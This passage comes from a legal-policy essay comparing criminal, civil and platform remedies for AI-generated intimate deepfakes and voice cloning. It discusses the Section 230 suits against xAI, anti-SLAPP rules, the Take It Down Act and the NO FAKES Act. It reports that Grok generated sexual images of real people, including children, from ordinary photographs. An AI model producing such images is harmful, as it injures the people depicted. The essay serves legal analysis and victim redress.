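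Criminal courts also order payments that offenders cannot make. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that federal offenders owed $110 billion in restitution at the end of the 2016 fiscal year, of which prosecutors considered $100 billion uncollectible because the offenders could not pay. A sentencing judge can make payment a condition of probation, which gives an offender who has money a stronger reason to pay. The $12,000 for counselling in the Lancaster case is much smaller than a $150,000 award, but it may be more likely to reach the victims.

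Victims of crime can also apply to state compensation funds, which reimburse expenses such as counselling without requiring a conviction. Many funds require a police report, so a victim who sues privately without going to the police may lose access to the one source of money that does not depend on the offender's ability to pay.

### Suing the company that made the image

A company like xAI can pay a large award. Section 230, however, may protect it from having to.

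Section 230 gives immunity only for other people's information, and it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in January 2026 over nude images of her that Grok had produced. Her lawyers argue that Section 230 does not apply because "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation", according to The Verge (2026). A social network usually receives a fake nude as a finished picture, whereas a Grok user supplied a clothed photograph and a short instruction, and xAI's software generated the body.

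xAI could reply that the user chose both the photograph and the instruction, and that Grok was a neutral tool. Courts have protected services that offer such tools. But in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a case about a flat-sharing website that made users answer discriminatory questions, a federal appeals court held that a service loses its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The unlawful part of a fake nude is the nudity, which Grok added. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument.

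None of the reported rulings in the Grok cases has decided the point. In the closest recent decision, in March 2026, a federal judge in northern California refused to dismiss a suit by investors who said fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms had cheated them. The investors' allegation that the scammers used Meta's generative AI tools was sufficient to defeat Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). The ruling does not bind other judges, and the investors still have to prove their allegations.

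Even if the plaintiffs overcame Section 230, they would still have to prove that xAI was negligent, sold a defective product or broke some other law.

| Who is suing xAI | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | A New York judge refused in July 2026 to delay moving her case to Texas |
| Four people in a proposed class action in San José, California | The judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas |
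| Three Tennessee teenagers and two women or girls from Wyoming and Wisconsin | The plaintiffs expanded their complaint in July 2026 |
| A British lawmaker | The company denied liability in November 2026 |

In their first months, these cases were mostly about where they should be heard. Since November 2024, X's terms of service have required users to sue in northern Texas. On the day St. Clair's suit became public, xAI sued her there for breaking that agreement. She replied that the terms do not apply to images other people made of her (Fortune (2026)), and her lawyers later called the countersuit "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360, *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026)). In January, a federal judge in New York declined to issue an immediate order against xAI but asked the company to explain why the court should not grant one later (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained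 After X.AI's Removal* (2026)). The judge then refused to keep the case in New York while a higher court considered St. Clair's objection to the transfer, finding that she was unlikely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).

The San José plaintiffs have done better so far. Three of them used X. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026) reports that one, a South Carolina woman, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January 2026 and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version. xAI argued that the three had accepted the Texas clause by clicking "Got it" and continuing to use their accounts. Their lawyers answered that the company had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009 under terms with no clause about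 future changes. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge let the case continue in California.

Courts disagree about such clauses. Another San José judge refused in August to send a privacy suit against xAI to Texas, because Grok's sign-up and chat screens had not given users clear enough notice of the terms (PPC Land (2026)). But xAI could point to three judges in the same district who had enforced X's clause. A woman who has never had an X account may be in a stronger position than one who has, because she never agreed to the clause.

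xAI also wanted the San José judge to pause the suit because of related criminal proceedings. The fourth plaintiff, who is not alleged to be an X user, learned in February that her father had been arrested on charges involving child sexual abuse material. She alleges that he used Grok to alter childhood images of her. If the judge had agreed to the pause, a criminal case could have delayed the claims of three people who had nothing to do with it.

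The most serious allegations are in the suit that began with the three Tennessee teenagers. One of the newer plaintiffs, a Wyoming woman in her twenties, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph taken when she was about eleven. She says xAI sent only one report about her to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and did not provide her stepfather's IP address, even after officials asked for it several times. Investigators eventually found and charged him, and he killed himself two days after they searched his devices. She learned from the prosecution what he had done, but it could give her little else. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes how she had to deal with her own abuse while helping her mother through the loss.

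The five plaintiffs want money and better safeguards, and they accuse the company of negligence, defective design, creating a public nuisance, producing abuse material and benefiting from sex trafficking. They have also sued Stability AI, whose image model allegedly powered the app used on the Tennessee teenagers. That claim will be harder to prove, because anyone can download Stability AI's models and remove the restrictions, and the company usually cannot see what people make with them. The plaintiffs' lawyer argues that Stability AI knew how to prevent abuse, because it filtered sexual material out of the data for a 2022 version, then reversed that decision when users disliked the result. Stability AI says it has strong safeguards and calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong".

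### What victims say they want

Researchers have interviewed far more victims of real intimate images than of fakes. The largest set of interviews covers 75 victims in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. *Seeking Justice and Redress for Victim-Survivors of Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (Rackley, McGlynn and colleagues, 2021) draws on these interviews, concentrating on the UK, and concludes that the police, websites, employers, universities and schools consistently failed victims. It recommends specialist support and a public office for online abuse, and argues that the aim should be to help victims regain control.

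New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 combines a criminal offence with a cheap civil process. A victim first complains to Netsafe, an online safety organisation, which tries to resolve the matter. If that fails, she can ask a court to order the material removed or an apology published, but the court cannot award damages. *Devastating, Like It Broke Me* (Henry, Gavey and colleagues, 2022), which draws on interviews with victims there, still describes serious shortcomings in how the police and others responded.

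Part of the reason may lie with the police. *Policing Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (Henry, Flynn and Powell, 2018) draws on interviews with 52 Australian police officers, lawyers, support workers and others, who described inconsistent laws, scarce resources, problems with evidence and officers who blamed victims or played down the harm. The deepfake victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had similar experiences.

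All of these studies rely on volunteers, and victims whom the police treated well may have had less reason to take part. The studies also don't show what proportion of victims would choose money over a prosecution. They are more useful for showing what victims can mean by "justice". For *Kaleidoscopic Justice* (2019), McGlynn and Westmarland interviewed 20 victims of sexual violence, not image abuse in particular. The interviewees wanted consequences for the offender, though not always prison, as well as recognition, dignity, a voice in the process and fewer victims in future.

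The remedies provide these things very unevenly:

| A victim may want | Removal request to a platform | Prosecution | Lawsuit against the maker | Lawsuit against an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image gone | Within 48 hours, one platform at a time | Police may seize his copies | An order to delete, which binds him | May stop the tool; old copies remain |
| To know what happened | No | Often, if police search his phone | Yes, unless he refuses to answer | Perhaps, from company records |
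| Money | No | Documented losses | A fixed sum, if he can pay | Possibly a large sum, after years |
| An apology | No | Only if he offers one | Only if he agrees to one | Unlikely |
| Punishment | No | Yes | Only through punitive damages | Only through punitive damages |

Removal is the most urgent need for many victims and also the cheapest remedy. The Revenge Porn Helpline, a free British service, says it removes about 90% of the images it reports. The remaining 10% amounts to tens of thousands of images, mostly on foreign sites that ignore its requests. A related tool, StopNCII, lets an adult create a digital fingerprint of an image on her own device, so that participating platforms can block copies without receiving the picture. A deepfake victim can use it only if she has a copy of the fake.

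Even successful removal may not end the fear that an image will reappear. Lawyers for the Wyoming and Wisconsin plaintiffs say both live with that worry. The mother of one said her daughter feels "a complete lack of control over who has seen these images", according to Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms in the case. No court can order every unknown recipient to delete a file, so lawyers cannot promise that every copy will be deleted.

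An apology costs the offender almost no money, but victims have difficulty getting one. American courts rarely order apologies, and defence lawyers often advise against apologising while a case is pending because the other side could use the apology as an admission. A settlement can include an apology. New Zealand's courts can order a published apology, though a victim who wants people to forget the picture may prefer a private letter.

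Victims of the same abuse can also want different things. Francesca Mani, another of the Westfield girls, did not join Doe's lawsuit and campaigned for new laws instead. Her mother, Dorota, told TAPinto that suing "was never really my thing". She thought the boys should be accountable but was content to let the police and prosecutors decide how accountable, and they charged nobody.

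## How much lawful speech each remedy puts at risk

In July 2025 the animated series *South Park* broadcast a realistic AI-made scene of President Trump stripping naked in a desert. The Take It Down Act exempts matters of public concern, so a prosecution would almost certainly have failed. A television company can pay lawyers to confirm that before it broadcasts. A student who makes a similar video about her town's mayor may have no lawyer to ask, and may delete it to be safe. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech because they fear legal trouble.

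### Fear of prison and fear of a lawsuit

Criminal law may deter more lawful speech than private lawsuits do because it can send people to prison. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sending minors "indecent" material online, partly because people who were unsure what the word covered might stay silent rather than risk two years in prison.

But before the student can be imprisoned, a prosecutor has to think the case worth bringing, a judge or grand jury has to find probable cause, and a jury has to find her guilty beyond reasonable doubt. If she faces prison and can't afford a lawyer, the state has to provide one.

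A mayor needs nobody's approval to sue someone over a video they posted. The person sued has to pay for their own defence, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars if the case goes to trial. If the statute fixes damages at $150,000, a 10% chance of losing adds $15,000 to their expected cost, while deleting the video costs them nothing.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court recognised that people might fear damages more than prosecution. An Alabama jury had awarded a city commissioner $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained minor errors, while the maximum fine under the state's criminal libel law was $500. The justices also noted that criminal defendants have procedural protections that civil defendants lack.

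Prosecutors' power to decline cases protects lawful speech only if officials use it fairly. In 2016 police in Parma, Ohio, arrested Anthony Novak for running a Facebook page that parodied the department's page. He spent four days in jail, and a jury later acquitted him.

Who enforces a law also affects when a speaker can challenge it. If officials enforce it, she can often sue them before she publishes and ask a judge to block the law. If only private people can enforce it, there is usually no official to sue, a problem abortion providers faced when they challenged a privately enforced Texas law in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021). She would have to publish first and raise the First Amendment as a defense if someone sued her.

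### Rulings on real intimate images

Most of the important rulings on intimate-image laws come from criminal cases. In October 2015 a Vermont woman sent nude pictures of herself to a man in private Facebook messages. Rebekah VanBuren, who called herself his girlfriend, got into his account, posted the pictures publicly and tagged the woman in them. She later asked a police officer whether the woman had "learned her lesson", according to the opinion in *Vermont v. VanBuren* (Justia). Prosecutors charged VanBuren under a law with a maximum sentence of two years. The trial judge dismissed the charge, finding that the state had not shown that civil penalties were inadequate.

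The Vermont Supreme Court upheld the law in 2018. The justices refused to classify the pictures as obscene or to invent a new category of unprotected speech, so they applied strict scrutiny. They found the state's interest compelling because the pictures had no connection with public affairs and could do severe harm. They also noted that other laws already forbid doctors and banks to reveal private information, and that hardly anyone thinks those laws violate the First Amendment.

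The justices thought the law was narrow enough because it defined the images precisely and excluded matters of public concern. A prosecutor also had to prove that the defendant knew the person had not consented, that the defendant meant to harm her or make a profit, and that the disclosure would harm a reasonable person. To be safe, the justices narrowed the law further by reading it to exclude pictures the person depicted had shared in a way that undermined any reasonable expectation of privacy.

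VanBuren argued that a civil remedy would restrict speech less. The majority rejected this, citing *Sullivan*, and held that neither civil nor criminal penalties are always milder. In a footnote, it accepted that severe criminal penalties can chill speech when a law is vague or broad. On this view, a clear criminal law may threaten less lawful speech than a vague civil one.

Justice Marilyn Skoglund dissented. She thought the legislature should rely on lawsuits, perhaps with triple damages and legal fees. The state had argued that most victims cannot afford to sue and that many defendants could not pay a judgment, but Skoglund considered the likely success of a lawsuit irrelevant. This is the weak point of her dissent, because courts applying strict scrutiny normally ask whether a less restrictive measure would work about as well. The answer depends heavily on whether victims can afford to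 sue and can collect damages.

Under the narrower reading, the court upheld the dismissal of the charge in 2019, because the state had accepted that the woman was not in a relationship with the man when she sent the pictures and had no evidence that he had promised to keep them private. VanBuren had a public defender throughout, but in a civil suit she would probably have had to pay a lawyer or represent herself.

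In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court took a different approach. Bethany Austin found nude pictures of a neighbour, and the texts that came with them, on an account she shared with her fiancé. After they separated, he told relatives that she was crazy and no longer cooked or did the housework. She sent relatives and friends a letter with her version of the break-up and enclosed the messages and four of the pictures. Prosecutors charged her with a felony under a statute that did not require proof that she had meant to hurt anyone.

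The court upheld the law by five votes to two under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial government interest and forbids a law to restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The majority treated the law as a privacy rule rather than a restriction on content because, in their view, it depended on how the defendant obtained the picture and whether the person in it had consented. The two dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down. Austin's letter illustrates the speech at stake, since she had a reason to correct her fiancé's story, though she could have done so without the pictures.

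*Revenge Porn and the First Amendment*, a law-review comment, explains that in April 2018 a Texas appeals court struck down the state's revenge porn law, which ignored the intent of the person sharing the image. The judges worried that someone could commit a crime by forwarding a picture without knowing that it was private. In 2021 Texas's highest criminal court upheld the law by interpreting it to require that the defendant knew about, or consciously disregarded, the facts that made the picture private. The National Association of Attorneys General counted four attorney general's offices that had successfully defended such laws over about four years. In Vermont and Texas, though, judges upheld the law only after narrowing it.

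### What carries over to fakes

Some of the Vermont court's reasoning applies to a fake nude of a private person. Such an image contributes nothing to public debate, and it can humiliate her and attract harassers. But the comparison with doctors and banks fails, since a fake reveals nothing private. The court also relied on the expectation of privacy to narrow the law, and that is hard to apply to a picture of something that never happened.

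The Illinois reasoning is even less useful because the maker of a fake often starts with a public photograph, so a law against fakes has to depend on what the finished picture shows. Courts would therefore probably apply strict scrutiny. The government also can't win just by showing that the picture is false, because in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court protected a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor. But an intimate deepfake injures an identifiable person, which his lie did not.

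The closest precedents involve children. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), a man put the face of his eleven-year-old half-sister onto a sexual picture of an adult. A federal appeals court assumed that this was speech and applied strict scrutiny, but upheld the charge because it saw no less restrictive way to protect the child. Other federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment does not protect such pictures at all. Protecting children is an unusually strong interest, so a court could reach a different result when the pictures show adults.

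*Doe v. Boland* (2012) shows that prosecutors and plaintiffs can treat the same pictures differently. Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer, turned stock photographs of two girls into sexual images to demonstrate in court how hard it is to tell real pictures from altered ones. Federal prosecutors let him avoid a conviction by signing an agreement and publishing an apology. The girls' families then sued under a federal child pornography statute, and he had to pay $150,000 to each girl. An appeals court rejected his free-speech defence, noting that he could have made the same demonstration with innocent pictures. Only the prosecutors were free to consider his purpose when choosing the penalty.

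The most direct test of a law against the tools is now in Minnesota. In May 2026 its legislature banned nudification technology with only one vote against, and xAI sued five days before the ban took effect. In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban, writing that xAI would have acted sooner if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that officials can fine companies while the case continues. xAI's delay has little bearing on whether the ban is constitutional. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a better case than California did with its election law, because intimate images are much further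 from protected political speech.

### Election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video a parody, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, condemned it. In September Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

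One of them, AB 2839, relied mainly on civil suits. It covered realistic fakes reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received one could sue for damages and legal fees, even if the defendant had only reposted it. Satire was exempt only if it carried a prescribed label.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found California's election deepfake law far too broad. The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. It also required no proof that anyone had been deceived or harmed. The label it required would have filled the whole screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos, and he wrote that it would "kill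 the joke". He also found the law too vague for speakers to know what it covered.

The judge objected specifically to AB 2839's remedy because it let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar" and so created a real risk of malicious lawsuits, whereas defamation law lets only the injured person sue. He cited *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), which concerned an Ohio law that made certain false statements about candidates a crime. Anyone could file a complaint under that law, so the justices worried about complaints from political opponents. The danger comes from letting uninjured people start cases, and it can arise in criminal law as well as civil law.

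Mendez suggested that California could have limited the law to lies about when and where to vote, or to fakes that actually interfered with voting. He also suggested letting only injured candidates sue. Most intimate-deepfake statutes already have a similar limit, because they give the right to sue to the person depicted.

AB 2655, the other California law, required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez ruled against it under Section 230 because it regulated platforms. California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their brief the following March, according to Kohls's lawyers in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

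Minnesota chose a criminal law in 2023, and Kohls also challenged it, alongside Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. The trial judge refused them an injunction, finding that Kohls had no standing (a personal stake that would allow him to sue) because the law did not cover his labelled parodies. Franson lost because she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in February 2026, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026).

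X filed its own suit against the Minnesota law, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment and conflicted with Section 230. In July 2025 the judge put X's constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal ended but let the Section 230 claim proceed (Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025)). That December she declined to rule for X because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. FindLaw explains that the law applies to people who share deepfakes, not to the platform.

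Montana required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-made content (MediaPost 2026, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*). The state's commissioner of political practices enforces campaign law. In September 2026, a federal judge found that the disclaimer law probably violates the First Amendment (Ibrahim 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*). The order protects a former legislator and his political committee (Lutey 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*), which had already been accused of breaking the law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

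| Law | Main means of enforcement | Ground of the decision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Civil suits, open to any recipient | First Amendment; vagueness | Struck down; California appealed |
| California AB 2655 | Removal duty on large platforms | Section 230 | Barred against X and Rumble; California appealed |
| Minnesota, 2023 | Prosecution | Delay and lack of standing | In force |
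| Montana | State regulator | First Amendment, provisionally | Blocked for two challengers |

Minnesota's criminal law is the only one of the four that no judge has blocked, but no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional, so this doesn't show that criminal laws are safer for speech. The California and Montana laws more likely failed because they singled out unflattering political material, and a criminal statute could have the same flaw.

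The remedy mattered to Kohls, however. California's lawyers also argued that the law didn't cover his parodies, but they had earlier told the judge that a voter might think the Harris video was real. Any voter who did could have sued him, whatever the state's lawyers thought. Officials' view of what a law covers reassures a speaker more when only officials can bring a case, although a later prosecutor may disagree.

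### Getting a weak case dismissed early

Lawyers call a suit that aims to silence someone a SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". Most states have anti-SLAPP laws that let a defendant end such a suit early. In California, the defendant first shows that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then produce enough evidence to show she could win. The exchange of evidence normally stops until the court rules. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees.

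Such laws can protect the press at a victim's expense. Katie Hill, a former member of Congress, sued the *Daily Mail* and others under California's civil law on intimate images after the newspaper published nude photographs of her. In 2021 a judge dismissed her claim against the newspaper, ruling that the pictures bore on her character and fitness for office. She owed the newspaper and other defendants about $220,000 in legal fees. The ruling allowed journalists to report on an elected official's conduct, but the fees may deter other victims with a public role from suing.

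These protections do not apply to federal claims, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Hilton v. Hallmark Cards* (2010). A satirist sued under the 2022 federal law therefore can't use a state anti-SLAPP law to end the suit, and would pay her own legal fees even if she won. The DEFIANCE Act would leave her in the same position. Congress could fix this by adding an early-dismissal procedure to the bill, which would burden victims little when the picture plainly has nothing to do with public affairs.

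In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a judge denies it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that platforms will face long and expensive lawsuits as a result. Large companies can afford these lawsuits, but a small forum might stop hosting controversial posts to avoid them. The ruling helps the people suing xAI in San José, because an appeal on immunity could have delayed their case for a year or more.

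### Wrongful removal

A removal duty can suppress lawful speech without anyone going to court, because a platform risks a penalty under the Take It Down Act only for leaving an image up. If a former partner falsely reports a photograph that an adult performer posted of herself, the Act, unlike copyright law, gives her no formal way to ask for its return and no claim for damages against someone who knowingly misrepresented the facts. The 48-hour deadline also leaves platforms little time to check a doubtful request. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

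Evidence from copyright suggests that some takedown requests will be wrong. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined about 1,800 requests, nearly all automated and concerning Google's search results. About 4% targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own, and nearly a third raised some doubt about their validity. A platform that granted 10,000 such requests unread would remove about 400 mismatched items. Requests under the Take It Down Act may be more accurate, because a person must sign each one and describe a particular image.

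German experience suggests that platforms don't remove everything users report. From 2018 a German law required large networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. In the first half of that year YouTube removed about 27% of the items users reported under the law, and Twitter about 11%. These figures don't show how many removals were mistaken. The German fines also targeted systematic failures, while the American penalty can apply to each violation, so American platforms may remove posts more readily.

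Nobody appears to have published a measurement of wrongful removals under the federal duty since it took effect in May 2026. The FTC's complaint site collects reports of platforms that fail to remove images, so its figures could show no wrongful removals even if they were common. Platforms could measure the problem by recording how often a second reviewer disagrees with a removal, and Congress could require the largest platforms to publish the results.

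### People whom abuse silences

A law that deters some speakers may also encourage others. In 2016 the actress Leslie Jones faced a campaign of racist and sexist abuse that included doctored photographs and fake nudes, and she shut down her Twitter account. Citron and Penney (2019) argue in *When Law Frees Us to Speak* that laws against such abuse make victims more willing to speak by showing them that the public values their participation.

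Penney tested this idea in an online survey in March 2015. He recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 1,212 of the 1,296 responses, split almost equally between women and men. He asked respondents to imagine that the government had passed a law with tough civil and criminal penalties for posting material online with intent to harass or intimidate someone. He then asked whether they would do various things online more or less often.

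| Activity | No change or more likely | Remaining respondents | Women's score relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending time online | 87% | 13% | +0.15 |
| Speaking or writing about certain topics | 62% | 38% | +0.07, not statistically significant |
| Sharing things they had created | 67% | 33% | +0.12 |
| Contributing to social networks | 56% | 44% | +0.15 |

Citron and Penney's conclusion that there was little evidence of a substantial chilling effect is not well supported by their percentages, which combine people whom the law would encourage with people whom it would not affect. The rest, who would presumably be less likely to do these things, made up more than a third of the sample for speaking about certain topics and 44% for social networks. Some may have been thinking of abusive posts, which the law was meant to discourage. But 69% of the sample agreed that the law would make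 them more careful about what they said in some contexts.

The differences between women and men in the last column are better evidence for the theory, though they are small, at a fraction of one step on the answer scale. They come from a regression that controlled for age, education, income, internet habits and privacy concerns. They show that women reacted more favourably to the law than men did, but not that the average woman would speak more than before. Privacy concerns about the law had a larger effect in the opposite direction on three of the four activities, with scores of up to −0.29.

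The survey asked people what they expected to do under a hypothetical law, and Citron and Penney acknowledge that their extension of the argument to intimate images needs further research. The survey also cannot help a legislature choose a remedy, because the hypothetical law included both civil and criminal penalties. A researcher could describe a criminal law to one randomly chosen group and a right to sue to another, and ask the same questions of victims of intimate deepfakes and people who make political satire, but nobody appears to have done this.

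## Voice copying, fraud and chatbots

A classmate who makes a fake nude is often easy to identify but has no money. He harms one particular person, and banning what he did removes almost no speech that anyone values. Other harms from generative AI differ on at least one of these points. An advertiser that copies a singer's voice can usually pay damages. A fraudster who copies a grandson's voice is probably abroad and using a false name. When a teenager harms himself after months of talking to a chatbot, his parents know which company runs it, but the same software also produces millions of lawful conversations.

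### Copied voices before AI and after

In the 1980s Bette Midler refused to sing in a Ford commercial, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court held in *Midler v. Ford* (1988) that she could sue, and a jury later awarded her $400,000. AI has made such imitation much cheaper, but the defendant is often still a business that a plaintiff can find and collect damages from.

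Rothman (2026), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Reframing Deepfakes* that the law behind such suits already covers AI copies. Almost every state lets people sue over unauthorised use of their name, likeness or voice, and no state has rejected the claim for living people. Rothman cites *Lehrman v. Lovo*, in which two voice actors say that a company paid them for recordings "for research purposes only" and then offered clones of their voices to its customers. In 2025 a federal judge in New York let their claims under the state's privacy law go ahead.

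Ginsburg and Austin (2025) call American protection against such copies "at best, scanty" in *Deepfakes in Domestic and International Perspective*. Copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds. If software learns a singer's voice from her albums and generates a new performance, she probably has no copyright claim, and she may not own the recordings. Many people who make these copies work abroad, where American intellectual-property law does not normally apply.

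These views are closer than they look, because Rothman accepts that some state laws cover only commercial uses, that losses can be hard to prove, and that not every state offers fixed damages or legal fees. Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms from these claims. Midler would still have a good case today, but a person whose voice has no commercial value may not find a lawyer.

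Criminal law can help such a person, though existing offences may fit poorly. In January 2024 a recording of a Maryland school principal making racist remarks spread online, and police concluded that the school's athletic director had made it with AI. Prosecutors had no offence aimed at voice cloning. The athletic director accepted a conviction for disrupting a school, without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail. Some states have since passed broader offences. Rothman cites a New Hampshire felony of knowingly making or sharing a deepfake to cause financial or reputational harm, and a Pennsylvania crime that covers cloned voices likely to deceive a reasonable person.

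### The NO FAKES Act

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, would create a federal property right in a person's voice and appearance, whether or not the person is famous. It includes no criminal offence, but the person copied could sue anyone who knowingly gave the public access to an unauthorised "digital replica", a highly realistic computer-made copy. Parents could sue on behalf of a child, and a record company could sue over copies of an artist under exclusive contract. Labelling the copy as AI-made would not be a defence.

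The plaintiff could claim her losses plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum if that was higher:

| Defendant | Fixed sum |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 a work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 a work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 a work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 a work |

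A fan who posted one fake duet would therefore owe at least $5,000, far less than the $150,000 in the federal law on intimate images. A platform that made no effort to comply would reach its liability limit after 150 displays of the same video. Section 230 would not protect platforms, because the bill counts as an intellectual-property law and Section 230's immunity does not cover such laws.

The bill would also make it much easier to identify anonymous posters. Someone who found a clone of her voice on a video site would send the site a signed notice. She could then give a court clerk a copy of the notice and a sworn statement. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue a subpoena for the poster's identity. That would save her the months that a John Doe lawsuit can take, but no judge would check her evidence before the subpoena was issued.

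After the notice, the site would have to remove the material as soon as technically and practically feasible. A site built around user posts would also have to remove later uploads that matched the material's digital fingerprint. The 2026 version added a way to object, which Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a law firm's summary, calls its most significant change. The person who posted the material could send a counter-notice, and the site could then restore it after at least 14 days unless the complainant sued. Anyone who knowingly sent a false notice would owe at least $25,000. The Take It Down Act has neither a counter-notice process nor a penalty for false notices.

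Lawful speech needs more protection here than with fake nudes, because people have good reasons to imitate public figures. The bill exempts news, commentary, satire and parody, as well as documentaries and biographical works that don't falsely appear to be authentic recordings. Unlike California's election law, it does not require satirists to add a label. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

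The exemptions may still do little to help a student if a video site removes her parody of a singer. She would have to sign her counter-notice in front of a notary, give her address and agree to face a lawsuit in federal court, and even then the site would not have to restore the video. If a platform reasonably but wrongly believed that a video was not a digital replica, it would owe only actual losses. That limit would not apply if the platform knew that the video was a replica but wrongly believed that it was a parody, so deleting the video would be safer.

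In *Tell Congress*, an Electronic Frontier Foundation article, Trendacosta (2026) objects that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" instead of targeting the real privacy harms. The objection has some force against the fingerprint rule, because software can detect a copy of a video but not whether someone reposted it to criticise it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026, as McDermott (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*. On 30 September, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Like the DEFIANCE Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

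### Tennessee uses both remedies

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voices to the state's law on names and likenesses. A person can sue over the unauthorised use of her voice or likeness in advertising, and over its publication by anyone who knows that she did not authorise it. She can also sue a company that knowingly distributes software whose main purpose is to copy a particular person's voice or likeness. A court can order the defendant to stop and to hand over his profits. Unauthorised use is also a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail.

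The criminal part of the ELVIS Act could help an ordinary Tennessean whose case is too small for a lawyer to take, if a prosecutor were willing to pursue it. It adds little for a recording star, because she can afford to sue and the people who profit from copying her usually have assets she could recover damages from. The Act also lets record companies enforce their artists' rights, so some plaintiffs will have large legal departments.

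### Who ends up controlling the voice

Rothman mainly objects that the new laws create a right a person can sign away. The ELVIS Act makes this right freely assignable, so a 19-year-old singer could sell control of her voice in her first contract. Rothman calls a deepfake made under such a contract "deceptively-authorized". It is legally authorised, but the singer never agreed to that particular use, and it harms her and misleads listeners just as an unauthorised one would.

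The NO FAKES Act would not let living people sell the right outright, and would limit licences to ten years. In *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (2025), an essay in The Regulatory Review, Rothman warned that the 2025 version could let an "authorized representative" license a person's replica without her knowledge, and that a vague phrase such as "in audio-visual works" might satisfy the requirement to describe the intended uses. She might then appear in pornography under a licence she never saw, which could undo some of the protection in the Take It Down Act.

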